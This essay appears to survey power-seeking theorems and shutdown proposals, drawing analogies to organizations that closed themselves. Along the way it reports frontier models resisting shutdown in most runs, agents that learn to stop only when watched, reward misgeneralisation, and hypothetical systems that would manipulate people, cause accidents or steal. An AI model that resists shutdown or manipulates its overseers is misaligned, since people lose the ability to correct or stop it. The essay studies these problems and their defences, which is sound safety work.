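David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions whether shuffling an agent's values tells us much about real agents. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives us a man who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out that way. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime.

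The same is true of organizations. 13P's founders chose a company that would end because they wanted to stage one play each. They didn't choose their aims at random, so those aims could favor closing even if most ways of shuffling them would favor staying open.

Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, and the agent can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Real agents that behaved this way would be easy to make harmless. But if they would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor predictor of what they will do.

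The second possibility seems more likely. Some of the original intuition still holds, because there are many different things to achieve in the world and very few in Dreamland. But this reasoning depends on a judgment about which differences an agent would care about, and the theorem doesn't provide that judgment.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. He says the theorems show, at most, that designers need to use some judgment. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work suggests that only a few tendencies remain if we assume so little: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. According to *The Veto Variable*, Gallow found only biases toward these choices, with no guarantee that an agent will make them.

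Even an agent that wants power may want only a moderate amount. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many charities raise money eagerly but would never consider stealing it. Someone arguing that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity must show both that power would help those systems and that they would want it enough to outweigh everything else they care about.

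### The people inside organizations

The people who run organizations have consciences, other careers and limited lifespans, and an AI system might have no equivalent of these. Feeney, for example, wanted to see his fortune put to use during his lifetime, a wish that makes sense only for somebody who expects to die.

The best reply is that people also have motives to keep an organization going, since employees want to keep their salaries and founders often want a legacy. But we can't measure how far these motives offset the motives for stopping.

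Organizations may also be too inconsistent to be a good test of a theory about ideal agents. Katja Grace, in the AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, points out that no physical system can fully maximize utility, because the calculations are too hard. A system can pursue a goal in familiar ways without searching for every possible means. Many charities probably work like this, and their leaders may never have seriously considered how to become as powerful as possible. But AI systems may also fall short of the ideal, in which case the theorems are less informative about them too.

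### Who set the limit, and why

Congress set the closing dates of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Resolution Trust Corporation. We learn little about what either agency was trying to achieve from its closing on time, just as a tenant who leaves when the lease ends may not have wanted to move out. We could treat Congress as the agent instead, but it gave up only a small part of its power.

The best reply is to rely only on organizations whose own leaders could have dropped the limit, such as Atlantic, Freedom to Marry, 13P and AA. These four are enough to refute the claim that capable agents seek power whatever their goals, but they are too few to show much about whether capable agents with most goals would seek it.

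Three of these organizations closed because their goals included an ending. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, so a defender of the thesis can accept these cases as exceptions. Still, the founders of 13P needed no advanced theory to give their company a goal with an ending. If people can easily create useful agents with such goals, it may not matter much that most mathematically possible goals have no ending.

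AA looks like a stronger counterexample, because it will probably never finish helping alcoholics and still refuses money. But its trustees refused money to stop donors and rich officials from changing AA's purpose. AA gave up some resources to keep its goal intact, which is another of the tendencies on Bostrom's list. *The Veto Variable* lists these tendencies as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, improving one's own thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources.

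Many founders of spend-down foundations similarly gave up the foundation's survival to protect its purpose. Instrumental reasons can therefore conflict, and an agent that gives up money or survival may be doing so for another instrumental reason.

### Growing before the deadline

Some of these organizations also sought resources before they closed. Freedom to Marry raised money for more than a decade, and Atlantic looked for good investment returns while it prepared to close. An agent that will stop later may still have a strong reason to grow first.

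Suppose an agent has ten periods in which to work. In each period, it can either produce output or spend the period doubling its future output. It starts with the ability to produce one unit per period. If it spends the first k periods growing and the rest producing, its total output is:

(10 − k) × 2^k

| Periods spent growing | Periods spent producing | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
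| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 7 | 56 |
| 5 | 5 | 160 |
| 7 | 3 | 384 |
| 8 | 2 | 512 |
| 9 | 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants as much output as possible should spend the first eight or nine of its ten periods growing, so the deadline stops its growth only at the very end. With m periods left and output at one unit per period, producing immediately yields m units, while spending one period doubling output first yields 2(m − 1). Doubling is better whenever more than two periods remain, regardless of how far away the deadline was at the start.

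A deadline has more effect on an agent that grows slowly. If each period of growth multiplies future output by g, another period of growth is worthwhile only if:

m > g / (g − 1)

At 10% growth per period, g is 1.1 and the agent needs more than 11 periods for growth to be worthwhile. With only ten, it should start producing immediately. Grace gives a similar example in the AI Impacts essay, where someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A player who could become far stronger in a few seconds would have a reason to do so, even in a short game.

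Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, which economists use to study why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. Atlantic followed a roughly similar path, since it managed its finances much like a perpetual foundation until its last few years.

A target, by contrast, removes the need for growth without giving the agent a reason to avoid it. If the agent needs only five units in total, it can produce one unit in each of the first five periods and stop, but growing wouldn't prevent it from reaching the target. An agent that also wants to finish quickly should still grow, because one period of doubling lets it finish in four periods instead of five. An agent that is unsure whether it has reached its target may have further reasons to continue.

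The size of the target matters too. A target of 100 units would require at least five periods of growth, because four would yield only 96. 13P's target of thirteen plays was modest for a group of thirteen playwrights. Malaria No More wanted to end malaria deaths in Africa, which was far beyond its starting resources. An organization with a goal like that has a good reason to keep growing, even if the goal has a clear endpoint.

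The cases therefore show only that some organizations stopped seeking resources when more resources would no longer have served their goals. That is too narrow to refute the claim that capable agents seek power. Before they stopped, many of these organizations behaved much as the claim predicts.

### When somebody else continues the work

An agent has less reason to survive if someone else will do its work just as well. Freedom to Marry had capable allies and gave most of its remaining assets to partners. A perfectly rational campaign that cared only about the right to marry might also have closed and handed over assets for instrumental reasons.

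A critic of the thesis can reply that an organization still loses control of the money it hands over. The partners had their own priorities, and nobody at Freedom to Marry could make them return the money if they spent it badly. Atlantic gave up even more control, because its money went to many grantees with different aims. These organizations accepted a loss of power, although their goals kept some support.

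This distinction would matter for an AI system, which might allow people to switch it off because it expects another copy to pursue the same goal. It would not be seeking its own survival, but its willingness to shut down would do little to limit what the copies did together.

### Corporations, governments and more capable agents

Grace's comparison with corporations, in the AI Impacts essay, concerns a later step in the argument about AI. She reasons that the usual grounds for expecting advanced AI to ruin the future seem to apply to corporations too, but few people expect corporations to ruin it, so the argument about AI "proves too much" or leaves something out.

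She argues that power-seeking corporations have caused problems that people can mostly control. Self-limiting organizations bear on the earlier question of whether goal-directed agents have to seek power at all. Someone could accept her argument and still think that nearly all agents want more power, or reject it and think that designers can create agents that don't.

Grace also argues that taking over the world is usually a bad plan. It would help with almost any goal, including her own wish for a good romance, if it took no effort or resources. But it takes so much of both that it makes no sense as a way to find a partner. She accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an advanced AI system, and asks whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan. The theorems about power don't resolve this question because they don't estimate the effort and resources a takeover would require.

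*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that she chose the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation. If the greatest risks come from the most powerful AI systems, we should compare them with the most powerful human organizations. The reply also weakens the evidence from organizations that closed, since none of them was nearly as powerful as a major government.

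*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. One such version would apply only to systems much more capable than any organization. Grace leaves room for this by saying that the argument about AI should mention whatever differences make corporations safer.

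Tarsney's analysis suggests why capability could matter so much. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent with absolute power could achieve it at least as well as it could in any other situation. An agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power might therefore make large sacrifices or take large risks to do so. But if an agent has many strong rivals, seeking power is risky and can rule out other things it might want, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence is then a much weaker guide to what the agent will do.

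Every organization that closed had many stronger rivals. Freedom to Marry could have become a general gay rights group, but it had no chance of controlling the country. Its decision to close shows that a successful organization can turn down a few more years of ordinary influence. We can't infer that its leaders, or an AI system with a similar goal, would turn down nearly unlimited power.

The claim that capable agents seek power is also supposed to apply to ordinary resources. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to acquire more of them even if it can't take over the world. AA and Freedom to Marry could have kept resources at little risk but chose not to. These cases are therefore reasonable evidence about modest power-seeking, but almost no evidence about takeover.

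### From founders to training

Power-seeking depends on design in the weak sense that people have designed some goal-directed organizations that gave up money or closed when they could have continued. It doesn't follow that AI developers can reliably design systems that do the same.

A founder can write down a goal in ordinary language, choose people who already understand it, and correct them if they get it wrong. Feeney gave his colleagues an essay to read and helped pick trustees who agreed with him. Developers who train an AI system usually reward behavior and hope the system learns the goal they had in mind, but it may learn something else.

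Thorstad discusses several examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to use keys to open chests. When researchers put it in an environment with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, a developer might try to train a system to stop after finishing a task and accidentally teach it to stop only when somebody is watching.

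He doesn't think such examples support a prediction of catastrophe, because they often involve very simple systems, while language models have learned a great deal about what people mean and value. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

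This shows that a language model can recognize a terrible plan described to it. It is weaker evidence about what such a model would do if it acted on its own and the harmful step were less obvious. Thorstad himself notes that bad goals can be hard to detect in a complex system, and that a system with such goals might have a reason to hide them.

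## Giving an AI system a goal that ends

13P, Atlantic and Freedom to Marry closed because their goals included an ending. AI researchers have proposed similar goals for artificial agents. They have also proposed a goal that gives the agent no reason to prefer running for a longer or shorter time, which has no clear match among organizations.

An agent with one of these goals should be both safe and useful. Developers also have to produce the goal through training, whereas founders can choose people who already share it.

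### A target the system can reach

The simplest way to copy 13P is to give a system a bounded target, such as making a thousand paperclips, after which it would seem to have no use for more resources. Nick Bostrom objected in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the system may still seek more, because it can never be completely sure that it has finished.

Goldstein and Robinson set out the assumptions behind this objection in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). The agent maximizes expected utility, is never certain of any claim about the world, and cares only about whether at least a thousand paperclips exist. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded.

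Suppose the agent makes a thousand clips and is 99% sure of its count. Each extra round of checking and making spare clips removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

| Extra rounds | Probability of success | Gain from the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | – |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. The agent puts no value on the steel and electricity that another round would use, so it pursues even a tiny gain. Goldstein and Robinson call this behavior entrenchment and warn that it could continue until the agent competes with people for resources.

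A target of exactly a thousand clips may help, because it gives the agent a reason not to make spares, although the agent could still recount them forever. A target with a deadline is safer, because nothing the agent does after the deadline can change whether it succeeded. But the agent may keep working if it isn't sure what the date is.

Developers could also penalize the agent for using resources. If each round subtracted 0.0001 units of utility, the agent would stop after two rounds, because the third would add only 0.00009. Developers would have to set a suitable penalty for everything the agent might use up or damage.

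Another reply is that the agent doesn't have to maximize anything. It could accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success, and then it wouldn't need extra rounds of checking. People often settle for "good enough", and 13P didn't need an investigation to confirm that its thirteenth play had opened. But this rule permits drastic plans as well as modest ones. Seizing a steelworks would also give the agent at least a 99% chance of making a thousand paperclips, so it still needs a reason to prefer a gentler plan.

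Training might not produce a bounded goal. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a system meant to make a thousand paperclips could instead learn to make as many as possible. If it never gets past a thousand in training, it earns the same reward with either goal, and its developers can't tell which one it has by watching it. 13P's members, by contrast, could set their limit of thirteen by agreeing to it.

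### A limited time horizon

A closing date limits when results count, but not how much the agent tries to achieve before then. Developers can get an effect similar to a closing date by discounting future rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in 20 steps is worth about 1.2 now.

Discounting reduces what an agent would pay to survive. If it can earn one unit in every future step by staying on, and nothing if someone switches it off, then staying on is worth:

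γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

This comes to 99 units at γ = 0.99, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.5. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proves a more general result in *The Shutdown Problem*: the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

An agent that cares only about the next 30 days has no reason to stockpile money for next year, but it can still have a reason to resist shutdown, because it would lose almost all of that time if someone switched it off tomorrow. To discourage the agent from gaining power, the horizon also has to be short compared with the time the agent needs to become powerful, since an agent that grows quickly may have reason to keep growing until just before a deadline.

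An agent with a fixed end date has less to gain from survival as the date approaches, much as Atlantic had little left to preserve by 2016. But if the agent always cares about the next 30 days, its reason to survive stays the same, because its horizon moves forward each day.

Short horizons make agents worse at long tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) reports that discounting led language-model agents to take fewer turns, and that their accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard tasks. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 per turn, for example, a correct answer is worth 0.60 after ten turns but only 0.36 after 20. A hasty method that takes ten turns and works two-thirds of the time therefore earns more on average (0.40) than a careful one that takes 20 turns and always works (0.36).

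Mild discounting may reduce performance very little. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it shortened language models' answers to math problems without making them less accurate, though the paper's theory predicts that heavy discounting would favor short answers over correct ones. Both papers are about efficiency, so they give some idea of how impatience affects performance but don't show how much it improves safety.

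*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar problem for a shutdown timer, which gives an agent a goal that makes it prefer to shut down after a set period. There may be no period that is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. Foundations face this problem less, because a foundation that stays open for 15 years poses little danger.

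Developers can easily add a discount factor to training, but it controls which behavior earns reward and only indirectly affects the goals the system develops. A system could learn to work quickly and still have goals that extend far into the future.

### A system that wants to be shut down

Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board while supporting its abolition. Goldstein and Robinson propose the more extreme case of an AI system whose only final goal is its own shutdown.

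If such a system could reach its off switch, it would press it immediately and do no work. Developers would therefore put obstacles in its way and remove them in return for useful work. For example, they could lock the switch in a safe with an electronic code and open the safe when the system had finished its tasks. If the system became good enough at hacking to break the code, it would open the safe and shut itself down, and the developers would learn of this dangerous ability without anyone getting hurt. Goldstein and Robinson call this a tripwire.

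They also think shutdown is easier to specify than a goal like human flourishing. Developers could define it as computing use below some threshold, and reward the system in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. The goal should also lead to less entrenchment, because a system that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded.

The main worry is that the system might cause harm in order to be shut down. If people will switch it off after it either writes a thousand good reports or causes one serious accident, causing the accident would probably get it shut down sooner. Nate Soares and colleagues raised a related worry in 2015, that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down.

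Goldstein and Robinson reply that this kind of failure gives developers another chance, since the system shuts down instead of fighting them. They imagine a system that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. Its developers could build the next version to shut down slowly when it misbehaves. They would cut its computing power until it could do almost nothing but was still on. The system would then be shut down sooner if it drew the cute animals.

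This seems a good answer when the misbehavior is a disturbing picture, but it is much weaker if the first misbehavior could be a disaster. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may be impossible to design suitable obstacles for a superintelligent system, but doubt that anyone could easily prove this. Thornley and colleagues add that the system might do serious harm while trying to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

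Training could also produce a goal that differs slightly from the intended one but has very different effects. A system that learned to value pressing the shutdown button, rather than shutting down, might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. One that learned to shut down as many times as possible would have a reason to make sure people kept restarting it. A system that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them all. Even a system with the intended goal might resist attempts to change it.

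Companies may not want to sell a system that is always trying to shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking systems to test their methods and then give the systems they release other goals. They concede that the released systems would lack the tripwire.

The comparison with organizations is less reassuring than it seems, because Kahn and Wolfson cared about what their organizations achieved and so had no reason to sabotage the work to finish sooner. For a shutdown-seeking system, the work is only a means of being shut down.

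### Making shutdown neither better nor worse

Soares and colleagues instead tried to design a system that would neither seek shutdown nor avoid it, an approach called utility indifference. The system has one set of values for normal work and another that favors shutting down, and pressing a button switches it from the first to the second. A correction makes continuing and shutting down equally attractive in advance. If the system expects 100 units of utility from continuing and 20 from shutting down, it gets an extra 80 when someone presses the button. It therefore gains nothing by guarding the button or tricking people into pressing it.

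Soares and colleagues recognized that the correction has side effects. The system acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) adds that the system would make long-term investments even if people were almost certain to switch it off before the investments paid off.

The two values also have to match exactly. If the system comes to expect 101 units from continuing and the correction stays at 80, it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train a system to keep the values equal than to train one that seeks shutdown.

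### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley's proposal doesn't need this balance, because the agent never ranks a longer life against a shorter one. He calls a possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
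- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers option A to option B if it always chooses A over B, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They might also choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If they valued pistachio and plain mint equally, they would always choose mint with chips over pistachio. Similarly, a POST agent doesn't start to prefer a longer life to a shorter one when the longer life gets better.

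Economists call such preferences incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that safe systems need incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as a game between a person and an AI assistant.

### Why the agent won't pay to delay shutdown

Thornley imagines that training has gone badly and the agent cares only about paperclips. People want to switch it off. It can allow this, or it can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

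| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. A POST agent compares the choices within each column. If it lasts one step, it gets one paperclip by allowing shutdown and none by resisting. If it lasts two steps, it gets three by allowing shutdown and two by resisting. Allowing shutdown gets it more paperclips in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

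This result also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, a customer who is happy to let a wheel choose her ice cream won't bribe the shop to rig the wheel. Thornley uses the term neutrality for the resulting behavior, in which the agent never gives anything up to make one lifespan more likely than another.

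Outside a simple game, neither resisting nor allowing shutdown determines when a POST agent will shut down. Both leave some chance of every lifespan, so the agent can compare the two choices one lifespan at a time instead of choosing between them at random.

Sometimes one choice is better for short lives and another is better for long ones. With a few more assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent will choose X over Y whenever:

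Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y)

Here uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length, which its choice may affect. A POST agent leaves out these probabilities, so it acts as if it can't influence how long it will last.

Such an agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now or $3 in the next step, but it might shut down before then. Taking the $1 scores 1 if it shuts down early and 1 if it doesn't, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

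POST limits only the agent's interest in survival. A POST agent may still seek money and computing power if they help at each possible lifespan. It could also make copies of itself. Thornley argues that exact copies would allow shutdown too, but POST doesn't limit how many copies there could be or how much they could own together. The Hutterites' rule about dividing likewise doesn't limit the growth of the whole group.

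### Objections to Thornley's proposal

A POST agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown, but it may block shutdown by accident. The paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the best site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

The agent might also arrange in advance to survive only if things go well. In one of Thornley's examples, it can build a robot that will resist its shutdown after good news. This raises its average earnings in the longer lives from $2.50 to about $3.33, because more of those lives are profitable. Thornley accepts that this is a flaw, but expects it to matter little in practice because building the robot would use up resources. Once the news has arrived, the agent would have no reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown.

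Some philosophers worry that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited. The ice cream customer might trade mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she started with. An agent that noticed this risk might change its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent could keep its incomplete preferences without losing anything by planning never to accept plain mint after giving up mint with chips.

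A more serious problem is recklessness. An agent that ignores its effect on its own lifespan will also ignore some good reasons to behave. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running in the next step, it will earn another $100. Working gives it a 99% chance of still running, and stealing only 1%. On average, working earns about $100 and stealing about $3. But for any given lifespan, stealing earns $1 more than working, so the POST agent steals.

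Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, who can then retrain it to care about not stealing. This works if people notice the problem and can repair the damage. It wouldn't help much if the first reckless act were a catastrophe.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on the lost performance. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and an agent can press a button to add three more and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps are worth a thousand coins. Thorstad's game has no uncertainty, so Thornley could say it is unlike the real world. But Thornley's own example of the stealing agent shows that the loss can also be large under uncertainty.

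Whether this loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely other systems are to resist shutdown. Thorstad suspects a system that cares about people's wishes would take an urgent request to stop as a sign that something was wrong. In an experiment he discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

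These results support Thorstad's view that clear instructions can solve much of the problem in current systems. But Thornley intends POST as a backup for systems that don't care enough about people's wishes, and experiments with mostly cooperative models provide little evidence about such systems.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train agents with what they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times, and its reward for collecting a coin is:

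reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- c is the value of the coin.
- m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of the length it chose, so a perfect short life and a perfect long one start out equal.
- N is how often the agent has already chosen that length in this series of games.
- i is the number of the current game, and k is the number of possible lengths. (i − 1)/k is therefore how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had spread its choices evenly.
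- λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

The reward falls when the agent chooses a length it has already used too often. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in both of its first two games. In the third game, (i − 1)/k is 1. Choosing the long length again gives an exponent of 2 − 1 = 1, which multiplies the reward by 0.9. Choosing the short length gives an exponent of 0 − 1 = −1, which multiplies the reward by about 1.11.

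The agent can't alternate between short and long lives, because the developers prevent it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that any strategy that maximizes this reward over a series of games does both perfectly.

### What the experiments found

The researchers measure the two behaviors separately. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how random its choice of length is:

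neutrality = −Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

Here p(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

In the first experiments, simple agents moved around a small grid with coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. Each agent was trained and tested on the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) later trained neural networks on 976 grids, many of them rotated or reflected versions of others, and tested the networks on 200 grids with new designs.

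In the team's updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, the researchers gave two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 2,048 written scenarios. Each scenario had a good and a bad option for a short life, and a good and a bad option for a long one. The researchers then tested the models on 500 scenarios involving other kinds of tasks.

| System | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
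|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Neural networks, PPO training method | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Neural networks, A2C training method | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

DReST made every system choose the length of its life much more randomly, with little or no loss of usefulness by this measure. The neural networks were more useful than ordinary agents on new grids, although they did worse on the grids they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness stopped them from memorizing the training grids. But this measure ignores the coins that an agent misses by choosing a short life, which is the loss that concerns Thorstad.

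DReST also depends on m, the most an agent could collect in a life of a given length, which may be hard to calculate for real tasks. Thornley and colleagues found that a rough estimate of m can be enough. When they left m out of the formula and varied the value of one coin from 0.1 to 10, keeping the other at 1, neutrality remained above 0.5.

A more important test is whether this training makes a model less willing to make sacrifices to delay shutdown, which DReST doesn't directly reward. The researchers wrote another 500 scenarios in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every lifespan, as resisting does in Thornley's paperclip example, so a neutral agent would never choose to delay.

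| Model | Average probability of delaying shutdown | Scenarios where delaying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before DReST | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after DReST | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before DReST | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DReST | 23% | 0% |

Training on choices between fixed lifespans therefore changed how the models chose when lifespans were uncertain, as Thornley had predicted. But the average probabilities were still well above zero. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing the person overseeing it, and DReST reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. These models also chose from short lists of written options, rather than working on long tasks in which they could find their own ways to resist shutdown.

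### Can training produce the right goal?

Thornley argues that POST should be easier to train than good values. Developers can easily observe how long the agent chose to keep running, so they are less likely to reward the wrong thing. He also expects systems to learn the rule more reliably because it is simple and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

The control tests had mixed results. In one set of scenarios, delaying shutdown improved the score at every lifespan, so an agent with the intended preferences should have delayed it. Qwen favored doing so, but Llama tended not to. Llama seems to have learned something closer to "don't influence shutdown" than the rule Thornley described. This mistake is probably safe, but it shows that similar training can teach two models different rules.

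Researchers disagree about how much a system's training reveals about its behavior in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modeled a system that is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and showed that most of these goals can favor avoiding shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad objects that modern systems learn general concepts and apply them to new cases. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

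Thorstad's objection is persuasive for ordinary requests, but less so for shutdown if training includes few examples of shutdown. DReST could help by providing many.

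## Expiry dates and budgets set from outside an AI system

Developers can't be sure what goal a system has learned in training, so they also need limits that work whatever that goal is. Outsiders set such limits for organizations. Congress set a closing date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, and lenders require a special-purpose company to own only one shopping mall. The nearest equivalents for AI are permissions that lapse, fixed budgets and restrictions on what each deployment may do. Someone also has to decide when to renew them.

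### AI as a set of bounded services

The idea of AI tasks with limited time and resources comes largely from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler observed that researchers studying very advanced AI usually imagined a single mind pursuing its goals, based on idealized models of human decision-makers. He instead proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job. Together they could eventually do any task a general agent could, including research to improve AI. The online forum LessWrong defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

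A translation service, for example, receives a document, uses a few cents' worth of computing, returns the translation and stops. Its task is then complete, so it has no reason to keep running.

But a collection of bounded services can still grow without limit. If each service runs for only an hour but starts two new ones just before it ends, a single service will have turned into 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, after a day. Someone therefore has to limit what the services can start.

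Many of today's agents differ greatly from Drexler's services. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as a coding model for long-running projects. It condenses its earlier work so that it can continue after reaching the limit on how much text it can handle at once. That limit used to be a natural stopping point. Cho's *Securing Always-On Agents* describes agents built with OpenClaw that run 24 hours a day, manage calendars, monitor infrastructure and hand work to other agents. Cho's company sells security tools for such agents, but OpenAI also runs persistent agents. It keeps them in restricted environments, gives them their own identities and has their actions reviewed automatically.

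Many of these agents' jobs are still short. But an agent that monitors a company's servers never finishes, much as Alcoholics Anonymous never runs out of people to help. Customers want the agent to run continuously because they would otherwise have to keep restarting it. If a task has no end, a time limit has to come from outside the task.

### Permissions that lapse

An AI agent usually acts through other services, such as an email account, a bank or a code repository. Each service can require a credential, a digital pass that states what the agent may do and when the pass expires. Once it expires, the service rejects the agent's requests by default, and whoever issued the pass decides whether to renew it.

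OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of its public description of how its models should behave, applied a similar rule to agents. An agent had to work within a scope agreed with its user. Every scope needed a shutdown timer, after which the agent would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI suggested recording the scope in a form that software could check. One of its examples is an agent that books a business trip to London, for which the record might look like this:

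| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Allowed tools | The user's saved travel account |
| Latest time | 24 hours from now |
| Maximum cost | $4,000 |
| Tool constraints | Hotels near Canary Wharf |
| Additional details | Leave San Francisco to arrive on 15 March, return on 18 March |

A timer that an AI agent is trained to obey works only if the training succeeded. Other software can enforce the timer from outside, for example by canceling the agent's access credentials after 24 hours. A travel-booking agent that learned the wrong behavior in training might ignore the timer, but the travel account would still reject its bookings.

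Short-lived permissions do little good if nobody checks before renewing them. Suppose a permission lasts T hours, and the user has a probability q of noticing a problem at each renewal. If the problem starts just after a renewal, the user will take T/q hours on average to stop the agent. A user who reviews the agent carefully once a day and has a 90% chance of noticing the problem each time would take about 27 hours. A user who gets a request every 15 minutes, approves nearly everything and has a 1% chance of noticing the problem each time would take 25 hours. Asking 96 times as often would therefore save less than two hours.

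These numbers are invented, but OpenAI raised the same concern when it warned that asking for too many confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Texas legislators have more time to think than users confirming requests, and they still renew most of the agencies they review.

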